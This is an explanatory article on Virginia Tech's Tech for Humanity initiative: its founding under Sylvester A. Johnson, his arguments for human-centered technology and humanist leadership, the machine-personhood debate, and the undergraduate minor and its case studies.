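# Tech for Humanity at Virginia Tech under Sylvester A. Johnson

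## How Tech for Humanity began and who has led it

Tech for Humanity is an initiative of Virginia Tech, a public university in Blacksburg, Virginia. It deals with the effects of technology on society and the governance of new technologies, drawing on the humanities, social sciences and engineering. The university launched it in September 2019. Sylvester A. Johnson, a scholar of religion, race and technology, was its executive director from the launch until mid-2024, when he left for Northwestern University in Illinois. Johnson was also the founding director of Virginia Tech's Center for Humanities, which was involved in much of the initiative's history.

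Johnson, who did not train as a computer scientist, earned his first degree in chemistry and education at Florida A&M University and his doctorate in contemporary religious thought at Union Theological Seminary. His first two books are histories. *The Myth of Ham in Nineteenth-Century American Christianity* (2004) examines race and religious hatred, and *African American Religions, 1500–2000* (2015) covers democracy, colonialism and freedom in the Atlantic world. In 2017, he and Steven Weitzman published an edited volume on the FBI and religion. All three books deal with how systems of power produce inequality, an interest he later brought to technology.

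### The Northwestern project

Johnson's turn to technology came out of humanities research. From 2014 to 2017, he led a 20-member team of humanists and technologists at Northwestern University, where he then taught, according to his official biography on the Virginia Tech provost's website. The team built a proof of concept for a machine-learning system (software that learns patterns from data) to help scholars study a collection of early English texts.

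The system used named-entity recognition and topic modeling. Named-entity recognition software marks which words in a text refer to a person, a place, an organization or some other kind of thing. A historian with more books than anyone could read might use it to pull out every passage that mentions a particular city. Topic modeling is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and treats each group as a topic. The historian might use it to find books on trade or heresy that can't be identified by their titles, though a person still has to look at each group of words and decide what the topic is.

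Both techniques sort text, but neither can discuss it. In *Sylvester Johnson leads exploration at the intersection of technologies and humanities*, an October 2019 Virginia Tech profile, Johnson recalled asking himself whether a machine could read a humanities text and discuss its insights with human researchers, and whether that would mean thinking and reasoning are not unique to "biological humans". He said the question made him realize that technology is "not only technical" and raises profoundly human questions.

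That conclusion does not depend on the trial system having reasoned about anything. A team cannot settle what ought to count as reasoning with the kind of measurement it uses to count the place names its software finds, so a philosopher or a scholar of religion can contribute to that question.

Virginia Tech calls the system's proof of concept successful, but neither the biography nor the profile includes an accuracy figure or information on whether scholars later used it. The project matters to the history of Tech for Humanity mainly because Johnson says it led him to the subject. It also gave him several years' practice in running a team of humanists and technical experts, which is roughly what he later tried to do across a whole university.

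### The Center for Humanities

Johnson joined Virginia Tech on July 1, 2017, as a professor in the Department of Religion and Culture, assistant vice provost for the humanities, and director of a new humanities center in the College of Liberal Arts and Human Sciences. The college housed the university's humanities departments, where nearly 1,500 undergraduates were majoring or minoring, but the center was meant to promote the humanities across the university.

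When Virginia Tech announced the appointment in June 2017, it listed fairly conventional duties. Johnson would oversee faculty fellowships, grants to departments, and speakers and colloquia, and would lead the college's part in several digital publishing and digital humanities projects. The list did not include the governance of technology, but Johnson was already talking about it, or at least something close to it. He said in the announcement that academics had spent decades worrying that technology would make the humanities irrelevant, and that technology was now bringing the big questions of the humanities to the front of people's most urgent concerns.

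The university has given two dates for the center's beginning. The June 2017 announcement called it "newly established," and later accounts also put its founding in 2017, but the October 2019 profile says Johnson helped "officially launch" it in August 2018. Both dates can be right, because in 2017 the center had a director but no premises. Johnson was to work from his department's offices in Lane Hall until the university finished renovating the Liberal Arts Building, which it expected to do in the summer of 2018. The center would then gain what the announcement called "a significant physical presence." The official launch came in the same summer that the building was due, so 2017 was probably the year the university created the center and 2018 the year it opened to the public.

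### The launch in September 2019

Two years after Johnson arrived, Virginia Tech announced Tech for Humanity as a university-wide initiative with three tasks. It would pursue research within and across disciplines, convene leading thinkers and decision-makers from different institutions on critical issues, and help prepare undergraduates and graduate students to guide societies increasingly shaped by innovation.

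Johnson argued that it was time to act because innovation was widening the gap between what technology makes possible and what serves human society. He pointed to threats to privacy and democracy, and to fast progress in artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and human-machine interfaces. The university's president, Tim Sands, said that because Virginia Tech and its partners were creating these technologies, they had a responsibility to deal with access, ethics, policy and regulation "along with the development of the technology." On this view, ethicists should be involved while engineers are still designing a product and can easily change it. The provost, Cyril Clarke, tied the initiative to Virginia Tech's duties as a land-grant university, an American institution that began with a federal grant of land and has a public-service mission.

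The initiative was intended to "touch" all nine of the university's colleges, along with centers and institutes in Blacksburg, Roanoke and Northern Virginia. Its subjects included ethics, data, economics, sustainability and human-factor design, which means fitting machines to the people who use them. But the announcement contained no budget, staff numbers or deadlines, and it mentioned only two of the nine colleges by name.

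Johnson said that the university chose the name because it has two meanings. "Tech" can mean technology, which human-centered approaches should guide, or Virginia Tech, which commits itself to serving humanity. The second meaning suits the university's motto, *Ut Prosim* ("That I May Serve"), and the provost's office has since described the initiative as an expression of that motto.

Tech for Humanity began during a large expansion of technical education. Virginia had recently won the competition to host Amazon's second headquarters, and a centerpiece of its bid was a new Virginia Tech Innovation Campus in Alexandria, less than two miles from Amazon's site. Johnson cited the plans for this campus as evidence of the university's commitment to human-centered work. The plans only partly support his claim, because the campus's central mission was for the College of Engineering to train computer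 scientists and software engineers. The Center for Humanities had a supporting role. It would "help develop" technology policy, artificial intelligence ethics and similar guidance for innovations from the Innovation Campus and the university's other campuses. It is hard to tell from the university's own account whether the Amazon deal prompted Tech for Humanity or only provided a convenient setting for it.

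According to a profile of Johnson published a month later, the initiative would also build an international consortium of partners. It would work with companies, civic groups and civil liberties organizations that wanted technology to serve the public good, and use the university's Destination Areas, an existing program for collaboration between disciplines. Johnson also spoke of training a new kind of "technologist," an idea that later became an undergraduate minor.

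The initiative and the center were separate bodies with overlapping work. Tech for Humanity was a university-wide initiative meant to draw in and coordinate colleges, outside institutions and students from every field. The center was part of one college and supplied the humanities scholarship. Through the center, the two bodies were also to create new courses of study for that college's students, with an emphasis on the future of democracy. Because Johnson ran both, the separation must have been slight in practice, and an observer would often have had trouble telling which role he was acting in. The arrangement also left the initiative heavily dependent on him.

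He held both posts for nearly five years. The university expanded his role with a promotion, announced in December 2022 in *Sylvester Johnson named associate vice provost for public interest technology*. The center also continued to do work that had little to do with technology policy. In 2022, Johnson and other humanities faculty started Humanities Week, which became an annual event. He also worked with undergraduates to design an education program for the River North Correctional Center, a Virginia prison, and taught humanities courses there for two years.

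### The handover in 2024 and the years since

In 2024 Virginia Tech announced that Johnson would return to Northwestern and that Paul Quigley would become director of the Center for Humanities on July 1. Quigley, a historian of the American Civil War, had taught at Virginia Tech since 2013 and remained director of the Virginia Center for Civil War Studies. His stated goals for the Center for Humanities were to give humanities faculty more chances to collaborate, more visibility and more engagement with the public. He had used augmented reality to teach the history of slavery, but his goals for the center did not include governing technology.

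The same announcement described Johnson as executive director of Tech for Humanity. The center had a new head, but the announcement named no successor to Johnson at the initiative.

Johnson joined Northwestern's Department of Black Studies as a professor and said he planned to develop new collaborations between institutions on the ethical governance of technology. He also brought at least one project with him, Future Humans, Human Futures, which the Henry Luce Foundation has funded. He still leads it, according to his biography at the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS).

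According to that biography, the Library of Congress also appointed him Kluge Chair in Technology and Society for 2024. The chair belongs to the Library's Kluge Center, which brings scholars to Washington to work with the collections. Northwestern University's *Sylvester Johnson*, his entry in a directory of faculty experts, lists the same chair. But the Library's own publications suggest that Ainissa Ramirez, a materials scientist and science writer, held it for at least the first half of that year. The Library of Congress's *Kluge Center Welcomes New Chairs for Fall 2023* (2023) lists Ramirez as the chair from September 2023, and a guest post on the Kluge Center's blog still gave Ramirez that title in July 2024 (Library of Congress, 2024).

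These records need not conflict. Johnson could have followed Ramirez later in 2024, or the Library could have appointed him for a term that he took up afterward. The Kluge Center announces such appointments on its blog, where in 2024 it introduced David Harrington of the Kronos Quartet as Kluge Chair in Modern Culture. No similar notice for Johnson has turned up among the Library of Congress posts from that year. The evidence for the appointment is therefore what ACLS and Northwestern have said, and both have reason to know. The dates of any residence in Washington remain unclear.

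In September 2025, Virginia Tech's *Tech for Humanity* page, on the provost's website, still presented the initiative as a university-wide effort. The page repeated the 2019 language about human-centered approaches and the double meaning of the name, but it listed no director.

The parts that Johnson had led together now have separate heads. In March 2026 Virginia Tech reported that Joshua Grace, a historian of technology and development in Africa, had joined the College of Liberal Arts and Human Sciences as director of its Academy of Transdisciplinary Studies. The academy houses six minors, including Tech for Humanity, but the college did not name Grace leader of the initiative itself. The Center for Humanities also remains active. For 2026–27 it is sponsoring faculty groups that meet at least monthly on a topic of their choice, with up to $2,000 for each group, according to Virginia Tech's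 *Faculty Working Groups* (2026). The topic must interest one or more humanities disciplines but need not involve technology.

The most recent sign of the initiative is a page on the college's website, Virginia Tech's *Tech for Humanity* (2026), dated November 16, 2026. It is listed in the "About" menu, directly below the Academy of Transdisciplinary Studies. The college evidently still regards Tech for Humanity as current. The placement may also mean that the college has taken over the program, which used to report to the provost, but a menu is weak evidence of that. There is no known announcement of a new executive director in the more than two years since Johnson left. The university may have filled the post quietly, divided its duties among others, or let it lapse.

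## What Johnson means by human-centered technology

The phrase "human-centered" remained in use after Johnson's directorship ended, and most of its meaning at Virginia Tech comes from him. He does not seem to have defined it formally. The closest he came was at the launch, when, according to Virginia Tech, he said that human-centered approaches should "guide the study, development, and use of technologies." That covers which questions researchers take up, what engineers build, and how institutions use it.

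In *Future-Proofing the Future*, a Virginia Tech magazine article about the initiative, Johnson spoke of "making technology accountable to human interests" and said that the final test of a technology is whether it contributes to a society people want to live in. He means everyone's interests, and he worries most about people with little money or power. Together, these remarks suggest that technology is human-centered when human interests, fairly weighed, determine what people study, build and use, and when knowledge of history, ethics and social power informs those decisions.

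Human-centered design is a narrower idea than Johnson's. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) defines it in terms of users' needs, usability, ethics and well-being, with feedback from users throughout development. The two ideas differ most clearly when a technology's users are not the people it affects. In the Virginia Tech article, Rebecca Hester, a Tech for Humanity scholar who studied immigration, objected to using surveillance, such as microchips for asylum seekers, to address the problems of migration. A design team could make a tracking chip very convenient for its users, the border officials. Hester would first ask whether the underlying problem is immigration, perception or security, and only then whether it calls for any technology.

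The field of human-centered AI research overlaps with both ideas. According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), the field usually aims to build systems that improve human performance instead of replacing people. That paper describes an influential framework by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, which rates a system on two scales, human control and machine autonomy. Neither scale measures who owns the system or who loses by it. The field also has an ethical strand, which *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) describes as concern for the rights and values of people who work with AI or are affected by it. Johnson's view is closest to that strand, but he extends it to the distribution of wealth and the health of democracy.

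AI ethics often takes the form of a company or public body publishing a list of principles, such as fairness or a ban on weapons work, and expecting developers to follow it. In *Technology Innovation and AI Ethics*, an essay for research librarians, Johnson (2019) welcomed such lists as a beginning. But they leave developers in charge. Johnson wants other people to take part in the decisions, and he asks questions that developers could not settle alone, such as whether people should earn money from data about them.

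### The argument for humanist leadership

Johnson starts from the widening gap he described at the launch, between what is possible and what serves society. Taken literally, the claim that this gap is widening is hard to check, because new technology adds good options as well as bad ones. He gave a clearer version in October 2019, in a talk at the launch of a university fundraising campaign. According to Belmonte's account in *Cautionary Tales*, a dean's column, Johnson said that innovation "far outpaces our existing policies." There is good evidence for this. The European Union did not adopt its AI Act until 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT had made chatbots a mass product.

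Johnson adds that technology is social, cultural, political and economic as well as technical. This is the easiest part of his argument to accept, but it proves little by itself. Roads are also political, but it doesn't follow that historians should manage them.

The moral weight of Johnson's argument comes from his concern about inequality. In his Virginia Tech magazine essay *The Transformers*, he predicted that machines would increasingly shape decisions about finance, health care and social policy. People already disadvantaged by race, gender identity, disability or wealth would then face "greater marginalization" unless society changed how technology works. He cited no measurements there, but a hypothetical bank shows how this could happen. If the bank refused most applicants from one neighborhood for decades, its records would contain few successful borrowers from that neighborhood,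 and software trained on those records might go on refusing people who live there. The software might not make matters worse, since the loan officers it replaced may have been just as biased, but the risk still justifies checking such systems before anyone relies on them.

Johnson also implies that universities have treated technology as a matter for science and engineering alone, but Virginia Tech's own history is a counterexample. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher, joined the faculty in 1971 and within eight years was directing a program called Humanities, Science, and Technology. The program soon led to a Center for the Study of Science in Society, and a dean wanted the center to produce white papers on the social impact of science and technology. The center later became the Department of Science, Technology, and Society. Scholars at Virginia Tech had been studying these subjects for about 40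 years before Tech for Humanity began.

This history weakens the premise but may support the conclusion. If decades of study did not bring technology under better control, humanists may have lacked power more than knowledge. Johnson said something similar in an interview with the Association of Research Libraries (ARL), arguing that humanists should do more than study technology: "We must govern technology. That is different from the past."

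The argument is weakest where it moves from needing someone's knowledge to needing that person in charge. A court may need a DNA expert, but it leaves the verdict to the jury. Elected lawmakers and the people who have to live with technology both have a claim to govern it, and their claims seem stronger than a scholar's.

Katsipoutis-Varkanis (2021) covered a lecture Johnson gave that year at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania for the college's news site. According to the report, Johnson thought society would decide whether machines can be human in one of three ways: through money, through a seizure of political power, or through "some kind of accountability" to the most vulnerable. He considered "humanistic leadership" important for this reason. But professors are neither elected nor formally accountable to vulnerable people.

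A more modest version of the claim is easier to support. In his 2019 essay, Johnson asks for "a broad array of experts" and for teams that cross disciplines. That year, the Center for Humanities and Virginia Tech's Center for Human–Computer Interaction held a workshop at which historians, data scientists and community members examined how algorithms produce unjust outcomes. Johnson's premises support giving humanists a share in leadership, early enough to change a design and with real power to object. If he means that humanists should govern, he also needs to show that they would do it better than the alternatives, which he does in neither the essay nor the interview.

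### The 2019 essay

Johnson opens *Technology Innovation and AI Ethics* with Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. In 2017, Sophia gave a speech at an investment summit in Saudi Arabia, and the government then announced that it had made the robot a citizen. Some people were charmed, but others pointed out that the country denied citizenship to millions of immigrants, and that Sophia had appeared unveiled before an audience of elite men even though Saudi women were expected to veil in public. Johnson calls the grant of citizenship "a sure sign" that AI is as much a social issue as a technical one.

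The episode is very weak evidence about machines, because a government can announce what it likes at an investors' conference. The public reaction supports Johnson better, because people argued about justice for immigrants and women, and hardly at all about software.

The essay then contrasts Sophia and IBM's Watson, which could each do a few things well, with an ordinary person who can cook, compose music, read a chart and build furniture. Johnson wrote that no AI had this range, "at least not yet," and pointed to Microsoft's new partnership with OpenAI, which aimed to build one. That passage is now largely out of date, because a single general-purpose model can compose music, read charts, write software and prove theorems, although cooking and carpentry still require a body. Johnson also described Watson as learning about cancer treatment alongside doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, but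 in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business.

Johnson cites forecasts that digital technology would add about $100 trillion to the world economy in ten years, with about $15 trillion of it from AI. Drawing on the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, he argues that a shrinking part of humanity would collect most of the gains. If automation also destroyed well-paid jobs quickly, millions of middle-class people could fall into poverty, in a country that he says already treats its poor with contempt. The forecasts of total growth do not establish either outcome, because how a society divides the gains depends on who owns the technology and on taxes and wages. That fits Johnson's view that the problem is political, but it also means that the inequality he fears is not inevitable.

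The section on data and technocracy is about companies that predict behavior from thousands of facts about each person. Johnson's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used 5,000 data points per person and, he writes, had developed "effective means" of directing voters' decisions. This accepts the company's claims too readily. Its business model shows what it was selling, but showing that the product worked would require a comparison with similar voters whom the company had not targeted. Johnson's questions are still relevant despite the bad example. He asks how much data is too much for any one body to hold, and whether the law should make some data sets public so that nobody can profit from them.

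He also asked when AI systems would begin writing scholarly papers and whether the law should recognize them as authors. That was speculative in 2019, but AI now contributes to a good deal of published research, and mathematicians are arguing about who deserves the credit. Johnson's follow-up question was who should get the money if a system learns from academics' publications and then produces work that earns money, and this question has become more pressing as a result.

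Johnson discusses changes to the human body under the heading "Future Humans." Armies are pursuing exoskeletons, drugs and brain implants that would let soldiers carry more, sleep less or control weapons by thought. Similar technology has a more sympathetic use in medicine, where an implant might restore speech or movement. Johnson takes seriously the worry that such treatments could revive eugenics or narrow the idea of a normal body. But he doubts that everyone will refuse the chance to walk or hear again because of these ethical concerns.

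In the last part, Johnson considers what AI ethics should look like. He lists encouraging signs, including a gift of more than $188 million to the University of Oxford for a humanities center with an AI ethics institute, and a Stanford institute led jointly by a philosopher and a computer scientist. He also mentions Google's promise not to develop AI weapons. He then calls for more humanities funding and far more women and racial minorities in technology. His claim that there was "no regulatory framework" for innovation was an exaggeration even in 2019, when Europe's data protection law was already in force.

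A skeptic could read the same list as a record of good publicity. Virginia Tech presents corporate ethics boards, the hiring of humanities experts and corporate grants for academic research as signs of a new era, but a company that only wanted to look concerned could do all of these things. Google dropped its weapons promise in February 2025. CXM's *Is Human-Centric AI Just Marketing Spin?*, a trade press article, asks whether businesses that adopt such language have changed how they design AI or only given automation a new name. The same question applies to universities, and Virginia Tech had its own reasons to use this language. Johnson spoke about humane technology at the launch of a fundraising campaign, and the announcement of his initiative also promoted the Innovation Campus.

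None of this shows bad faith, since universities also raise money for things they believe in. A decision that required a sacrifice, such as refusing a grant or stopping a profitable project, would be better evidence of sincerity. Johnson and the university do not describe one in their explanations of the approach.

### Inequality and libraries

Johnson was blunter in a follow-up interview with Mary Lee Kennedy, ARL's executive director, than he was in the essay. He called "radical inequality" the greatest challenge facing humanity and rejected the view that the humanities should not try to solve problems. He said that learning has value in itself, but that knowledge should ultimately exist for the sake of people. He thought the opposite attitude came partly from privilege and helped traditional scholars exclude newer fields such as ethnic studies and gender studies, which had grown out of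 concern about suffering.

Kennedy asked what was new compared with the arrival of the internet. Johnson answered that machines had "never before made decisions about our lives and our society." Credit scoring is an obvious exception, since it had for decades helped decide who got a loan. Johnson also said that the United States already treats millions of prisoners as expendable and, unless it changes, will probably treat people whom automation leaves without work the same way. This comparison is more persuasive, because how an institution has treated people it does not need is at least some evidence of how it will treat such people in the future.

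In his 2019 essay, Johnson described how academic libraries spend billions of dollars on contracts with Elsevier, a publisher that also collects data about its users and sells insights from it. In his interview with ARL, he warned that libraries could become dependent on a few private platforms as "tenants" and go bankrupt. He wanted libraries to help create value from knowledge themselves, as "levers for public good."

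The phrase "human-centered" is not enough to decide whether this proposal is right. Suppose a university library could keep its journals free by selling analyses of what its readers search for. Poor students would keep their access, but every reader would lose some privacy. The essay asks whether libraries should make money from such insights "for ethical ends" and leaves the question open. Supporters and opponents could both call their position human-centered, because access and privacy are both human interests.

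Critics of human-centered AI have found the term just as vague in the wider field. Ryan (2025), in *We're only human after all*, counts more than 1,600 academic texts and 27 universities with laboratories devoted to it, along with Microsoft, IBM, Google, the World Bank and the European Union. A phrase broad enough to suit all of them can do little to settle disagreements between them. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* breaks the idea into attributes that include empathy, trust, usability and respect for rights, and these can conflict.

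In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) argues that AI cannot be anything but human-centered, because every AI system relates to human mental work and often hides it. Guest would ask whether a technology enhances a person's skill, replaces their labor harmlessly, or displaces the skill and does damage. For example, a calculator harms a child who has not yet learned to add, but not an adult. This question is narrower than Johnson's but much easier to answer.

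Johnson's version has more content than most because his concern with inequality means considering first the people with the most to lose. That rule would count heavily against microchips for asylum seekers. It does not settle the library case, since the students who most need free journals may also have the most to fear from surveillance.

### Who counts as human

A harder problem for human-centered technology is deciding who counts as human. In *Will intelligent machines become human?*, a talk at Virginia Tech, Johnson (2019) said that society would have to make this decision and work out how to protect the status of people who are increasingly part machine. Without a settled answer, it is unclear whose interests a human-centered approach should serve.

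Johnson has a historical reason for keeping it open. *Giving up the Ghost?* (Johnson, 2015), an essay he wrote while at Northwestern, describes how European elites from the colonial period onward drew a strict line between people, who had souls and reason, and mere things. These elites despised Africans and Indigenous Americans who seemed to treat some things as persons. In the Lafayette lecture, Johnson said that this theory, known as fetishism, had helped to justify slavery for centuries. The history is also relevant to his case for humanist leadership, because learned people built and taught the theory, which shows that an education in the humanities doesn't guarantee humane judgment.

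Sophia shows a different danger, that a state may offer a machine a status it refuses to people. Johnson's other main example is Claudia Mitchell, who lost an arm in a motorcycle accident and received a bionic one. She controls it with her brain, and it restored her sense of touch. According to Katsipoutis-Varkanis, Johnson argued that if Mitchell is fully human, then "at some level" machines must be able to take part in human subjectivity, or inner experience. He said that "perhaps" machines might literally become human, and called the question "ultimately a political one."

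The first half of this is right and important. A bionic arm or a brain implant does not make anyone less human, and the law should protect people who have them. The second half does not follow. A part can contribute to a person's experience without having any of its own, as a hearing aid does. Mitchell feels the touch, and nothing in the example suggests that the arm would feel anything if it were detached.

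Johnson's reading of Ibn Rushd, the 12th-century Islamic philosopher also known as Averroës, helps explain why. In Virginia Tech's *'Future Humans, Human Futures' to explore humanity* (2020), the announcement of a grant for his project on religion and technology, Johnson said that Ibn Rushd distinguished sensing from feeling. A tree might sense light and grow toward it, but Ibn Rushd thought only humans could feel love or happiness. On this view, neither a machine's sensors nor its words would be evidence that it feels. Johnson wrote that Sophia "responded with delight" to the news of her citizenship, but a robot can express delight in words without feeling it.

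Johnson later drew the line differently. *Can Robots Feel Pain?* (2023), the College of the Holy Cross's abstract for one of his lectures, gives Ibn Rushd's distinction as one between sensing and knowing, and applies it to AI that works with sensory data, especially through brain-computer interfaces. The change matters because a machine might know a great deal and feel nothing. Johnson had written in 2015 that it was becoming implausible to regard thinking and reasoning as uniquely human. If he still believes that, feeling is the better candidate for a boundary. But Ibn Rushd's claim that only humans feel seems wrong, since dogs seem to feel too, and it cannot settle whether a machine might feel, because that is what is in dispute.

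Some philosophical critics would say that the whole field's idea of the human is too simple. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) finds that prominent writing on the subject treats people as individuals who are much the same everywhere, and draws on Hannah Arendt to argue that human life is essentially political. *A plea for inhuman centred AI* draws on Jean-François Lyotard to argue for a view that allows for vulnerability. These criticisms apply less to Johnson than to most in the field, because he has treated the human as a political category from the start.

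Calling the question political leaves it unanswered. One way to approach it, which Johnson does not spell out, is to separate three meanings of "human": belonging to the species, having legal standing, and being able to suffer or flourish. Mitchell has all three, with or without the arm. Johnson notes in the ARL interview that corporations are "artificial people," but nobody thinks that a corporation feels pain. A state could likewise give a robot some legal standing without taking a position on its inner life. In most present disputes, such as those over loans or surveillance, everyone whose interests are at stake is plainly human, so Johnson's approach can work without a theory of machine minds. If a machine could suffer, however, an approach that considered only humans would be too narrow.

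Johnson has been working on a longer answer in his next book. The Chautauquan Daily's *Sylvester A. Johnson to talk work on human-centered approaches to tech* (2024) gave its tentative title as *Do Robots Have Souls?* After he moved to Northwestern, UNC Charlotte's *Phillips Lecture on Ethics and AI* announcement still described him as writing a study of human identity in an age of intelligent machines.

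## Training a different kind of technologist: the minor and its case studies

Johnson wanted humanists to share in governing technology, so some of today's students would have to learn how. Virginia Tech's main way of teaching them was an undergraduate minor, also called Tech for Humanity.

"Technologist" usually means a technical expert, such as a software engineer. Johnson wanted the word to also cover people trained in ethics, policy, equity and human identity. In Virginia Tech's *Mellon Foundation supports creation of a new Pathways minor*, which announced the minor's funding, he said the work would help redefine the term "to emphasize the role of humanists and humanities education." The definition matters because legislatures that want advice on a new technology tend to ask technologists.

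Johnson's center took the new definition to mean that a historian who has studied technology is a technologist, even without being able to write software. This is a bolder claim than saying that studying history and ethics makes an engineer a better technologist. In Virginia Tech's *Tech for Humanity Curriculum Development*, the center wrote that it was time for humanists "to take leadership of technology," and that humanities faculty would train the next generation to do it.

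Virginia Tech described the minor more modestly to students. In a flyer, it wrote that the minor "adds human perspectives to a solid base of scientific knowledge" and complements technical courses. The word "technologist" isn't in the flyer or on the minor's current web page. Most engineering students would probably have seen the minor as a sensible addition to their degree. That description is also easier to defend, because six courses can change how an engineer thinks about a design but can't teach a historian to judge whether an encryption system is secure.

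### The Pathways minor and the Mellon grant

The idea for the minor dates from 2019, when Johnson met with Rachel Holloway, the vice provost for undergraduate academic affairs, and Stephen Biscotte, the director of general education, and discussed how to bring Tech for Humanity into the undergraduate curriculum. The result was a minor in Pathways, the general education program that every Virginia Tech undergraduate must complete. Students in any major can take a Pathways minor, and its credits count toward their general education requirements. The university said the minor would therefore not add to the cost or length of a degree.

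This suited Johnson's purpose because engineering degrees leave little room for optional courses, and a minor that required an extra semester would mostly have attracted students who were already in the humanities. The promise depends on planning ahead, though. The minor takes 18 credits, and the university guarantees that it will cover at least three of six listed areas of general education, which range from critical thinking in the humanities to quantitative thinking. A first-year student could build a schedule around that, but a third-year student who had already met many of the requirements would be doing part of the minor as extra work.

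The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, a major American funder of the humanities, paid for the minor's creation. Its record, *Virginia Polytechnic Institute and State University* (2020), lists a 51-month award of $665,000, dated March 5, 2020. Johnson was the principal investigator. Faculty were to develop courses on technology policy, AI ethics, inclusion, history and culture, democracy and social justice. They would also write nearly 100 case studies that teachers anywhere could use for free.

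In December 2020, nine months into the grant, the College of Liberal Arts and Human Sciences announced an Academy of Transdisciplinary Studies to address problems too complex for any single discipline. In Virginia Tech's *New academy to braid disciplines together to tackle complex problems* (2020), Carlos Evia, a communication professor, explained the idea by noting that the root of "complex" means a braid. Evia was later the contact person for the minor, which the academy now hosts.

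### How the courses have changed

Virginia Tech has since rewritten much of the minor. The table compares the flyer, from 2025 or earlier, with Virginia Tech's 2026–27 catalog entry, *Tech for Humanity (TFH) Minor* (2026).

| Stage | Earlier curriculum | 2026–27 curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Introduction to Science, Technology, and Society (3 credits) | The Skeptic's Guide to AI; AI, Creativity, and the Art of Being Human (6 credits) |
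| Middle | Introduction to Public Interest Technology (3 credits); two electives (6 credits) | Innovation in Context (3 credits); two electives (6 credits) |
| Capstone | Two studio courses (6 credits) | One studio course, field study or undergraduate research project (3 credits) |

The minor still requires 18 credits, but a third of them are now for courses on AI. None of the earlier required courses had AI in its title.

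Both of the old introductions are still electives. Students choose one course from each of two lists, with Introduction to Public Interest Technology on one list and Introduction to Science, Technology, and Society on the other. At least one elective must be at the 3000 or 4000 level, and the flyer lists the two introductions as 2784 and 1504. Unless the numbers have changed, a student can count only one of them toward the minor and doesn't have to take either.

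The electives now range widely, including Biomedical Ethics, Technology and Disability, The Politics of Internet Governance, The Dark Web and Threat Analytics, and courses on science fiction and video games. Johnson's center had planned for the minor's courses to concentrate on inequality, through themes such as race, gender, labor and the environment. Introduction to Technology and Race is optional. The required courses may well cover these themes, although their titles don't include them, and neither did the titles of the earlier required courses.

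On its current page for students, *Tech for Humanity Minor*, Virginia Tech writes that the two AI courses explain "what AI systems do, what they cannot do, and what remains distinctly human." Teachers will often need to revise what they say about what AI cannot do, as Johnson's 2019 comparison between AI and a versatile person shows. An introduction to how societies adopt technologies should stay current longer, and Innovation in Context may provide one. The course codes place the AI courses in philosophy and English, and Innovation in Context in science, technology and society, which fits the center's plan for humanists to do much of the training.

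Halving the capstone's credits may be the greater loss, because the capstone is the part of the minor most like a technologist's actual work. According to the flyer, students would learn to identify a problem with both social and technical sides, study it with humanistic and social research methods, and consider a new design or policy. However, the new field study option might place some students in an organization that has such a problem.

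The minor is still a Pathways minor, so its practical advantage for students in other majors remains.

### The collection of case studies

In mid-2026, the Tech for Humanity collection in the university's online repository held 97 items, very close to the number of case studies promised. The 20 newest, which Virginia Tech lists with abstracts, are all case studies, by 14 authors. The repository also has at least five other case studies. Most of the remaining items are probably case studies too, but some may be course materials or second versions of the same case, so 97 is an upper limit on the number of case studies in the collection. Other cases may not be in the collection at all. The *Case Studies* page of the university's Tech for Humanity Lab lists 12 titles, including "The Pocket Assassin" and "iAuthor," and lists the Center for Humanities and Mellon as funders.

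About a third of the 20 newest cases are mainly about AI. The others cover subjects as different as the shipping container, plastic surgery, exoskeletons and Indigenous peoples' control of data about themselves. One is about how biochemistry has changed the way people think about food.

The repository dates all 20 case studies to June or July 2025. The grant's original 51 months, counted from the award, ended in June 2024, around the time Johnson left, so the collection seems to have arrived a year late, though the repository's dates are not always the dates of writing. *Masakhane* (Misra, 2025) describes a volunteer project that builds language software for African languages. The repository dates the case to July 2025, but Shalini Misra's own PI Tech Lab dates it to 2022 in *Resources*, along with three more cases that Misra wrote for the minor.

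Other cases do seem to be late. Kendall Giles's case on engineers cites web pages accessed on March 31, 2025, and Michael Kretser's case on robots discusses Tesla's plans for that year. The authors evidently worked over at least three years, and a batch of their cases entered the repository on August 7, 2025. Mellon may have extended the grant. Either way, the university kept publishing the work after Johnson left.

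The cases are free to read, but the descriptions of those in the collection could be more useful to teachers elsewhere. Title pages carry the phrase "Open Access Teaching Case," while the repository's record for at least one case reserves copyright and lists permission as a requirement for some uses. A professor in another state can assign that case without paying, but might need to ask Virginia Tech before publishing an adapted version.

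### The planned format and the Focus Buddy case

Johnson's center planned for every case study to have five parts:

1. A background discussion of the larger context.
2. A detailed narrative, either historical or a hypothetical story based on new technology.
3. Discussion questions.
4. A framework for objections to the main claims, to bring out the conflicts in the case.
5. A commentary that connects the case to humanistic principles.

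The objections are probably the hardest part to write, because the author has to argue against ideas the rest of the case may favor. They also matter most if the aim is to teach students to think, since a case without them can easily become a lecture.

Kretser's *Implanted Digital Assistants and the Future of Humanity* (2025) is a ten-page case set in the near future. Hailey is a high school student with ADHD whose wealthy parents choose a brain implant, Focus Buddy, instead of medication. A company designed the implant for people with severe physical disabilities, but it has become a popular consumer product. Users can do digital tasks by thought, get coaching from an AI and manage their day. An earlier version, Kretser's *A Case Study on the Future of Humanity* (2024), described the implant more simply, as a source of constant reminders through a link to a smartphone.

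Hailey does very well at school, but she withdraws emotionally and relies more and more on the AI. Her parents begin to worry about surveillance, her autonomy and the long-term effects. Kretser asks students to think about privacy, the company's responsibilities and government regulation. They also consider whether expensive implants would widen class divisions and whether race, gender or income should affect who gets access.

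The story works well because the benefit and the harm come from the same device. It also follows a technology from medicine into ordinary competition, a change that Johnson had discussed in his 2019 essay. If Hailey's classmates start losing places at good colleges to students with implants, their parents may feel they have to buy implants too. A class could also ask whether parents should be able to make this choice for a teenager, and who would control the data if the company were sold.

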